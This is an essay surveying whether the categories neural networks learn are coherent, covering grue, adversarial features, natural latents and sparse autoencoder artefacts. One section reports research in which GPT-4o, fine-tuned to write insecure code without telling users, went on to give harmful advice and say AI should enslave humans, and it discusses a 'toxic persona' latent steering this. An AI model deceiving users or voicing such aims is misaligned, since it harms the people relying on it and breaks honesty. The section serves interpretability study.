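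The philosopher Eric Margolis argued in 1999 that Murphy and Medin had conflated four questions: what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it does, what makes a set of objects a single category, and why concepts combine in one way and not another. For each question, he argued that either there is no general answer or comparing concepts to theories is of little help. The distinction is useful. Douglas's principle explains why "unclean animal" made sense to the people who used it, but it doesn't follow that it determines which animals the words refer to. I think the theory-based account is most plausible as an answer to why some groupings make sense to someone, and the experiments mostly concern that question.

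### Whether vectors can represent theories

A network's activations are lists of numbers, while a theory involves relations such as "poison causes bright skin". In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that vectors can represent such relations. On their view, a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation, much as a pair of integers can stand for a fraction if a program adds and multiplies the pairs by the rules for fractions.

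Adding vectors is not enough to represent a causal relation. The sum of the vectors for "poison", "causes" and "colour" is the same whichever one is the cause. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures that can keep such roles apart. One can multiply two vectors position by position, written ⊙, to bind an item to its role. For the frog, this gives

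$$y = \text{cause} \odot \text{poison} + \text{effect} \odot \text{colour}$$

Suppose each word is a random vector of 10,000 entries, each either 1 or −1. We can find the cause by dividing *y* by the vector for "cause". The first term becomes the vector for "poison", and the second becomes a random-looking vector unrelated to any of the words. The result has a cosine of about 0.71 with "poison" and close to 0 with "colour". Swapping the cause and the effect would produce a different *y*.

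This shows that a list of numbers can store a causal claim that a simple calculation can recover. Piantadosi and colleagues note that the same operations can build logical formulas and the graphs that causal models require. But people designed these encodings, and a trained network may not use anything like them. Because the format can represent any theory, it is little evidence of which theories, if any, a particular network has learned. Piantadosi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most advanced language models of 2024 still struggled with causal reasoning.

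### Removing an attribute from an image model

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's representations of attributes determine the category it assigns. They took their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts are parts of other concepts and act as causes in thought. They created images in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, consisted of ovals in a horizontal layout with clean edges.

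They tested five image models, three of them pretrained on other images. Linear classifiers read each model's final activations and predicted the class name and the separate attributes. The models passed three tests:

- They named about 98% of images correctly when the images differed only in the attributes that define the classes.
- Probes for an attribute worked on combinations absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was around 75% when the researchers trained the probes on one class for each value of the attribute, and higher with more classes.
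- Lovering and Pavlick could remove one attribute from the activations without destroying the others. They found the direction that best separated the values of, say, layout, and flattened the activations along it. The layout probe then did no better than chance, while the probes for shape and edge still mostly worked.

All five models failed the fourth test. If layout helps to determine the class name, removing it should make the name classifier confuse classes that differ only in layout. But the classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance. It seemed to use different information than the probes did.

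One possible explanation is that the models represented "dax" as a unit of its own, alongside its attributes. Another is that the removal was incomplete. If a network stores layout in two places, a probe that reads only one of them will fail once that one is erased, but the name classifier can still read the other. Lovering and Pavlick reported results after removing only the most prominent direction, and their method could remove only linear information. When they removed more directions, performance fell for every attribute, including the ones they wanted to keep. They said they couldn't tell whether the representations or the removal method was at fault, and suggested newer methods that might give a different answer.

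Lovering and Pavlick also checked whether the attributes combine gradually across layers. Classifiers could recognise classes only in layers where they could already recognise the attributes, as expected if the network builds classes from attributes. However, until the final layer, the attribute probes and the class classifier mostly made mistakes on different images. Lovering and Pavlick considered this mismatch inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree even if they rely on the same information.

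Even passing the fourth test would not have shown that a network had theories in Murphy and Medin's sense. The 18 classes include every combination of the three layouts, three shapes and two edges, so no attribute makes another more likely or explains it. "Causal" here means that the representation of an attribute affects the network's output. A network's representations of poison and bright skin could each affect its output even if the network represented no link between the two.

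### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of removing information from activations. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them in tasks that included recognising, producing and editing examples. Models often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly stated that it didn't rhyme.

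Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines testing models with exams designed for people. A few questions can reveal whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it will use the concept correctly.

The results show that a model can state a definition correctly and still fail to apply it, much as the probes and the name classifier diverged in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment. They don't show that the categories the model applies are gerrymandered, since it might sort examples by a coherent principle that differs from its stated definition. Failing to produce an example is also more ambiguous than failing to recognise one, since many people can define a sonnet but can't write one. The models in the study are no longer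 current, so newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

Consistent use would not establish an explanatory link either. A model that knew only that poison and bright skin go together could define the tropical frog, recognise it and describe new examples without contradicting itself. A better test would be to describe an invented animal to a language model, so that it couldn't rely on familiar stories about raccoons and skunks, and then ask about two individuals, one naturally bright and one painted. If the model treated only the natural colour as evidence of poison, that would suggest that it distinguishes a cause from a correlation. Repeating the test with unfamiliar attributes and less obvious interventions would show whether it applies the distinction generally.

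## Whether a category supports inference to new cases

Another possible criterion for a coherent category is that learning about some members tells you about the rest. For example, someone who knows that poison makes a kind of frog bright can predict something about frogs that no one has caught yet. Philosophers call this inference from examined cases to unexamined ones induction, and some categories support it much better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* contrasts copper, where one piece conducting electricity is a reason to think other pieces do too, with the men in a room, where one being a third son is no reason to think the others are.

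### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which categories meet this criterion. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if no one examines it before *t* and it is blue. Suppose *t* is the start of 2030. His argument has four steps:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. By the definition, each of them is also grue.
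2. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as they support "all emeralds are green".
3. The two claims disagree about an emerald that someone first examines in 2031. One predicts that it will be green and the other that it will be blue.
4. Both inferences have the form "every examined emerald has been F, so the next one will be F", so their form gives no reason to prefer either.

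Goodman concluded that induction works only with some predicates, which he called projectible. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that Goodman's problem differs from David Hume's older problem of how past regularities could justify any prediction. Goodman accepted that they can't, and asked why people treat only some claims as legitimate conjectures when others are equally supported.

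Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" can't by itself make the category suspicious. Suppose that a thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

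Grue is a gerrymandered category, but it is harder to detect than one that joins cat parts with car fronts. Every grue thing examined so far is green, so the known examples are as similar to each other as green things are, and their attributes covary in the same way. Convexity doesn't distinguish grue from green either, because it depends on the choice of dimensions. Grue things fall into two separate regions when the dimensions are hue and date of examination, but green things do when a grue–bleen dimension replaces hue.

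### Entrenchment, natural kinds and common causes

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so he favored "green" when the evidence for both is equal. This describes how people choose, but it gives little reason to expect their predictions to come true. Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the history of a word's use might be an arbitrary accident. Entrenchment also gives little guidance about a category that a network has just discovered, because nobody has yet used it to make predictions.

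Another answer appeals to natural kinds, which are categories that exist in the world independently of human goals, such as the chemical elements. W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity to track properties that were useful to their ancestors, so a category that seems natural is a reasonable basis for induction. One objection is that evolution can have selected only for past success, and before 2030, creatures that expected emeralds to be grue would have done just as well as those that expected them to be green. Buckner adds that Quine's argument doesn't show that categories people find unnatural must fail to support induction, especially in subjects such as protein folding that made no difference to our ancestors.

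Richard Boyd's account defines a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some underlying mechanism keeps together, and uses this to explain what makes a kind useful. Dogs, for example, share a body plan, a diet and many kinds of behaviour because of common descent and the way they develop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts such clusters with "round and green things", whose members share only the properties used to pick them out. Boyd's account also seems to explain what is wrong with "grue". Traces of chromium make many emeralds green, and the effect of chromium doesn't depend on when someone examines the stone.

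But Goodman's argument also applies to the mechanism, because all the evidence that chromium makes emeralds green is also evidence that it makes them grue. In 2009, Carl Craver raised another objection, that people's interests help determine which mechanisms count. A vet and an ecologist might draw the boundaries of a mechanism differently, and so group the same animals differently. The account still improves on Quine's, because it gives researchers something to look for besides a feeling of naturalness.

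### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates Goodman's problem for a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. Suppose the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The network might learn *x*, or it might learn *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1.

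| Photograph | Top-left pixel | Rule *x* | Rule *x* ⊕ *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

The rules give the same label to every training photograph but different labels to any photograph with a yellow pixel. No one expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the training data alone don't exclude it.

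Networks can fit almost any function, but this doesn't explain why they avoid such rules, since they can fit the wrong ones too. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that even histograms can approximate arbitrary functions. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

Aaronson and colleagues propose a bias towards sparse rules, which depend on as few input features as possible. The rule *x* needs one feature and *x* ⊕ *y* needs two, so a learner that allows only one-feature rules can't choose the second. They prove that if the true rule depends on at most *k* of *n* features, a number of training examples of about

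$$m = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d + k \log n}{\epsilon}\right)$$

is enough to ensure, with high probability, that every *k*-feature rule that fits the examples has an error rate of at most ε on suitable new data. Here *d* measures how flexible the rules are once someone has fixed the *k* features, and the tilde hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The number of available features matters surprisingly little. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log *n*.

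New data is "suitable" if it resembles the training data in the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. Other features can change arbitrarily, so if the learned rule is *x*, the pixel can turn yellow without doing any harm. If the learned rule is "on grass" and the true rule is "cow", the guarantee fails for cows on beaches, even though "on grass" is just as sparse as "cow".

Goodman's reply about language still applies. If someone records each photograph by *y* and by *z* = *x* ⊕ *y*, the unwanted rule is *z*, while the intended rule needs two features, *z* ⊕ *y*. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their answer assumes a world with distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, which still holds after the axes are rotated. But replacing *x* with *x* ⊕ *y* is not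 a rotation, so this version only reduces the dependence on how people describe the data.

### Coherence and people's inferences

People seem to rely more on coherent categories when they make inductions, according to several experiments that Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors review. Susan Gelman found in 1988 that children drew more inferences about natural kinds than about artefacts. Knowing that something is a tiger supports many predictions, whereas clocks have little in common besides keeping time. Bob Rehder and Reid Hastie found in 2004 that people generalise more strongly from coherent categories. They suggested that atypical members, such as penguins among birds, are a weaker basis for generalisation because they break the correlations people expect.

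In a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and Chevalier, five-year-olds heard that baseball players like apples and that board game players like bananas. They then met Pat, who played both. The experimenters considered baseball players the more coherent category, and most of the children predicted that Pat would choose the apple.

These results measure how confidently people generalise, not how accurately. Nobody could check whether Pat really preferred apples, and a person can generalise confidently from a false stereotype. The studies show that people treat coherent categories as projectible, but finding out whether they are right to do so requires checking their inferences against actual cases.

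Which attributes matter may also depend on what is being predicted. Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein found in 1994 that people considered an inference between tigers and hawks more convincing than one between chickens and hawks when it concerned behaviour, such as feeding at night. Chickens are more like hawks overall, but tigers and hawks both hunt. A category can therefore support some kinds of inference but not others.

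Researchers can test whether what a network learns carries over to new tasks. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points to transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a related task, often with little new data. This would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its original training set. But successful transfer doesn't show that the network uses the same categories as people.

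### Image patterns that people cannot see

A pattern can support inference to new cases without meaning anything to people. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. In a well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but a classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

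Many researchers assumed that such errors came from flaws in the networks or from noise in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often come from patterns that really do predict the label. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, and scaled it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

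$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

If an attacker can lower *y·f*(*x*) by 0.5 on every image, a feature that averages 0.8 falls to 0.3 and still points to the right class. A feature that averages 0.3 falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class, so it is useful but non-robust.

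Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn anything from such features alone. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked a target class at random, such as "cat", and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. They then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled, because the pictures still showed their original subjects. Because the targets were random, what the pictures visibly showed was almost useless for predicting the labels.

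A new network trained on this set still classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. It had learned "cat" from pictures of dogs and other things, using patterns that people can't see, and those patterns also occurred in real photographs of cats. In this sense the patterns are projectible, unlike "grue", which has the same track record as "green" so far but which everyone expects to fail.

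In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate and also fairly resistant to attacks. When they built the images from an ordinary classifier's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability to attacks therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

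The new photographs in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, so the patterns might not predict anything in pictures from another camera or website. A pattern can be projectible within one range of cases but not beyond it, just as the rule *x* ⊕ *y* works as long as the pixel is red.

### Whether these patterns are artefacts

Buckner accepts that the patterns aren't noise, but he warns against concluding that they are real attributes of cats. They might be artefacts, which are useful for prediction but partly products of the processing. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the sun was, though there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, if an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot marks where the jump is, but it rises higher than the signal does.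 A network's own layers might also produce artefacts like these, which would differ from method artefacts, which come from researchers' tools.

Patterns that people can't see might also be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold's success at predicting how proteins fold may depend on complex patterns that span a whole protein and that people can't grasp.

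Buckner suggests two tests for whether a pattern is an artefact. Researchers can look for the pattern with different learning methods, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in all of them. They can also change the pattern and observe the effect. If changing it in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably more than an artefact. However, he notes that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on its purpose, since a film director may want lens flares.

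Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the first test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built images containing either robust or non-robust features, both taken from classifiers trained with labels. They then trained networks on these images using several methods and measured how well a linear probe could read the correct class from each network. The table shows accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as a share of what the same method reached with ordinary images.

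| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88% | 65% |
| Contrastive (matching altered copies of an image) | 78% | 7% |
| Diffusion (removing noise from an image) | 86% | 14% |

The non-robust features were nearly useless to the methods that don't learn from labels. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also found that adversarial images made to fool networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

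The test favours robust features somewhat. All the non-robust features came from classifiers trained with labels, so the test left out any patterns that the other methods might have produced. A method that restores a whole image might also fail to pick up a faint pattern because the pattern makes up so little of the picture. The results are strong evidence that these patterns are not generally useful, but weaker evidence that they are unreal, since an attribute can be real and still be useful for only one purpose.

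A more recent explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network's directions overlap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that ordinary images activated few interfering directions, while adversarial images activated many at once. Average interference was about twice as high in a non-robust model as in a robust one. On this account, an attack combines the effects of many small overlaps, which together act as evidence for another class. The error then comes from how the network stores its categories, and the categories themselves could be coherent.

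*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that training against attacks makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. In real photographs, researchers don't know in advance which features are robust, so the explanation is harder to check. There may also be more than one kind of adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit useful features.

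Freiesleben draws the narrower lesson that a panda's shape should outweigh its fur texture, even if some of that texture is typical of gibbons. On this view, the network gives a real but minor cue too much weight. A pattern can support inference and still be a poor basis for the category someone wants.

### Emergent misalignment

How a network generalises can show which things it groups together. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About a fifth of its answers were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with what its developers intended. It sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers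 to these questions.

Models trained on similar insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training requests explained that the code was for a class on computer security. The models that did become misaligned had therefore generalized from a category closer to "harming someone who trusts you", or to the kind of assistant that would do so, than to "insecure code" alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this grouping inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the model's activations before and after training on harmful examples. Several latents became more active, including one they called the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers,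 and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced misaligned answers.

This experiment is some evidence for one coherent category. A single direction affects many kinds of bad conduct, much as the mechanism in Boyd's account holds a cluster of properties together. The experiment also intervenes directly on that direction, as Buckner recommends. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) adds to this evidence by using a direction found in one misaligned model to suppress misalignment in others trained on different harmful data.

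Other results suggest a looser grouping. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, so learning one kind of misconduct did not reliably lead to all the others. Wang and colleagues also found several relevant latents, some connected with sarcasm. A model imitating a villain and one being sarcastic may give similar bad advice for different reasons.

The category might also be coherent but group speakers, as the quotations suggest, rather than acts of "bad conduct". In stories and online text, characters who deceive people also tend to threaten and insult them, so a network could learn this cluster just because these behaviors occur together. Such a network might miss harmful acts by a polite, well-meaning character. To distinguish the two categories, researchers could test whether the latent responds to harm by characters who don't talk like villains. They could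 also train models on many separate kinds of misconduct and check whether each spreads to all the others, as one would expect if the model treats them as a single kind.

### Convergence between learners

If different learners independently arrive at the same category, the best explanation may be that the category exists in the world. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world contains summaries of information that a wide range of learners will come to use, and most human concepts are such summaries.

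Wentworth and David Lorell have made this more precise with what they call natural latents. (These are variables in a learner's model of the world, not units of an SAE.) With two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂, a variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\Lambda = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

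The equation for the probabilities means that once you know Λ, knowing one observation doesn't help you predict the other. The other condition means that you can work out Λ from either observation alone. Suppose *X*₁ is the front half of something and *X*₂ is the back half, and the possible things are cats, cars and birds. The variable that records which of the three it is roughly meets both conditions. A variable that records only whether it is "a cat or a car" fails the first, because even if you know it is one of these, seeing whiskers at the front still lets you predict a tail at the back. So this definition excludes the arbitrary union that scored well on the principal-component measure.

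It also explains why learners might converge. Suppose two learners assign the same probabilities to the observations, but one uses the natural latent Λ and the other Λ′. Once Λ is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and either one is enough to determine Λ′. If two independent observations each determine a quantity, that quantity can't vary, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. The same argument works in reverse, so the two learners must divide things up the same way.

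The proof doesn't show that natural latents exist for most everyday categories. Even "cat" meets the conditions only approximately, because the two halves of a black cat share a colour that isn't part of what "cat" means. The proof also assumes that the learners agree on all the probabilities. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue disagrees with everyone else about emeralds in 2031, so the proof leaves open a version of Goodman's problem, which is why learners should agree about cases that none of them has seen.

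*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the matching captions. For each item, they measured the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models, so two shared neighbours gave a score of 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the highest average score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues said it was unclear whether this reflected strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

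In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. They corrected for this with a null baseline, measuring similarity again after scrambling which items corresponded. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about how far apart they are did not. This supports the more modest hypothesis that networks increasingly place the same items near each other.

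Even when networks do converge on the same category, the convergence needs an explanation before it counts as evidence of a natural kind. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained classifiers learn similar non-robust features, which is why an image that fools one often fools another. Li and colleagues found these features almost useless to networks trained by other methods. Networks that share data, objectives and architecture can also share shortcuts and artefacts. Convergence is stronger evidence when the networks differ in these respects, as vision and language models do, but captions and photographs both reflect what people choose to record.

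Agreement between whole representations is also weak evidence that their individual parts match. Two networks can place the same things close together while dividing the space into different units, and even SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents when their random seeds differ.

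## Whether the units found by sparse autoencoders are coherent categories

The evidence that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are coherent categories is that many of them have a recognisable meaning. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models and found latents that were easier to name than neurons. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and latents with similar directions responded to Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. However, the latents may not be the categories the network uses if training an SAE with a different random seed produces different ones.

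Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had a language model describe every latent, not just selected examples, in two SAEs of about 32,000 latents each. They then scored each description against the latent's activity. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. Latents from untrained networks can also score well, so these scores need to be compared with a baseline.

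In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which are language models that turn a whole text into one vector. In the largest SAE for Google's Gemini embedding model, they found 114,762 pairs in which one latent's category seemed to fall under another's. Some pairs formed chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

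People usually name a latent based on a sample of the inputs that activate it. Researchers find problems when they look for inputs that should activate it but don't, or when they compare it with the latents of another sparse autoencoder.

### Splitting

The categories an SAE finds depend partly on how many latents it has. Bricken's group found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it was replaced by three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as splitting if the inputs that activate it are approximately the union of the inputs that activate several narrower latents, and few inputs activate more than one of the narrower latents.

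*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied splitting with a task where the right answer is always known. The researchers prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, for the first letter of a word, and looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. One SAE had a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier that used both latents recognised the letter much better than one that used either alone. Splits like this were more common in SAEs that allowed fewer latents to be active at once.

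A category can split into narrower categories that are also coherent. Lowercase and capital letters are both sensible categories, just as robins and sparrows are. But it is hard to work out which level of category the network uses. The network could have a category "bird" even if an SAE had latents for robins and sparrows but none for birds.

### Absorption

A more serious problem, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption, occurs when a general latent survives but stops responding to some members of its category. Gemma Scope latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every such token and on nothing else. But it did not fire on "short", even though Gemma could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

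To find which latent carried the information about the first letter, Chanin and colleagues set each latent's activation to zero and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right letter. For "short", zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then trained a linear probe for "starts with S" and removed the probe's direction from latent 1085. After that, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so latent 1085 had come to indicate the first letter.

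A calculation with two latents shows why training rewards this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and everything else about "short" by a direction *t*, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation vector is then *s* + *t* for "short" and *s* for any other word that starts with S. Suppose "short" makes up 5% of the inputs and other S words make up 20%.

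In the readable solution, one latent detects *s* and adds *s*, and the other detects *t* and adds *t*. In the absorbed solution, the first latent still adds *s* but computes its activation from *s* − *t*, so its activation is 1 for most S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The second latent detects *t* and adds *s* + *t*. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but their activations differ.

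| Input | Share of inputs | Activations, separate latents | Activations, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words starting with S | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "Short" | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Everything else | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| *Average total* | | *0.30* | *0.25* |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to the average total activation, so training favours absorption. SAEs often require each latent's direction to have length 1. The second latent then needs an activation of √2 to add *s* + *t*, and the average total is 0.27, still lower than 0.30. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its limited number of active latents to represent something else.

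Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small SAE trained on four artificial attributes. The SAE learned one latent for each attribute when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one attribute occurred only with another. A weaker form remained when the narrower attribute occurred without the broader one 5% of the time. In that case, the latent for the broader attribute had an activation of 0.67 when both were present and 1 when the broader one was alone.

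They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates. In a different SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000 latents, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens starting with that letter, and that a latent for fragments containing "st" fired on 306 of them.

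Latent 6510 activates on words that start with S, except for *short*. This category is gerrymandered, since *short* starts with S too. The network itself gives the right first letter for *short*, so the exception is an artefact of the sparse autoencoder. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the latent would have no reason to suspect the exception.

### Merged attributes

An SAE can also merge attributes that the network keeps apart. With too few latents, it can reduce its error by adding part of one attribute to the direction for another, which researchers call hedging. Suppose attributes *a* and *b* have perpendicular directions of length 1, half of the inputs with *a* also have *b*, and the SAE has a latent for *a* but none for *b*. If the latent adds *a* + *βb* whenever *a* is present, the average squared error on those inputs is

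$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)^2$$

A pure latent, with *β* = 0, has an error of ½. Setting *β* to ½ reduces the error to ¼, so training mixes half of *b* into the latent's direction. This hedging would occur even without the sparsity pressure that causes absorption.

Peng and colleagues found a latent in their 4,096-latent SAE for Gemini that responded both to mathematical transforms and to a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, two groups of robots in the *Transformers* films. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for the word "transform", the film franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change. The smaller SAE's latent looks like a spurious grouping, but it may have mixed these concepts only because the SAE had too few latents.

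Allowing too few active latents can have a similar effect. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. If only one can be active, the SAE needs nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and none of them represents blue alone.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often SAEs merged clusters, using artificial data with 12 overlapping clusters of points. For each cluster, they took the latents that fired on all its members and found the region where those latents fired together. With about two latents active per input, 59% of clusters in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs had the same region as another cluster. With about 64 active, roughly three-quarters of the regions in both types of SAE contained no other whole cluster.

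However, allowing more active latents may fill gaps in one category while making another too broad. In the Gemma SAEs, the probability that a general latent fired when a narrower one did rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99 as the number of active latents increased. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a progression from absorption to proper nesting to polysemanticity.

### Disagreement between training runs

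Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs find the same latents when only the random seed differs. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same texts in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the directions the encoder reads and once using the directions the decoder adds. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

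Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs.

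Latents found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some found in only one run were also clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, often in other languages. So a latent found in only one run can be coherent, and a single SAE probably misses many coherent categories.

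Requiring one-to-one matches may exaggerate the disagreement. If one SAE has a latent for "L" and another has separate latents for "l" and "L", they contain much of the same information but may share none of these latents. Still, the low overlap makes it hard to claim that an SAE lists the network's own categories. Paulo and Belrose explain that the training loss has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

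### The search for a canonical set

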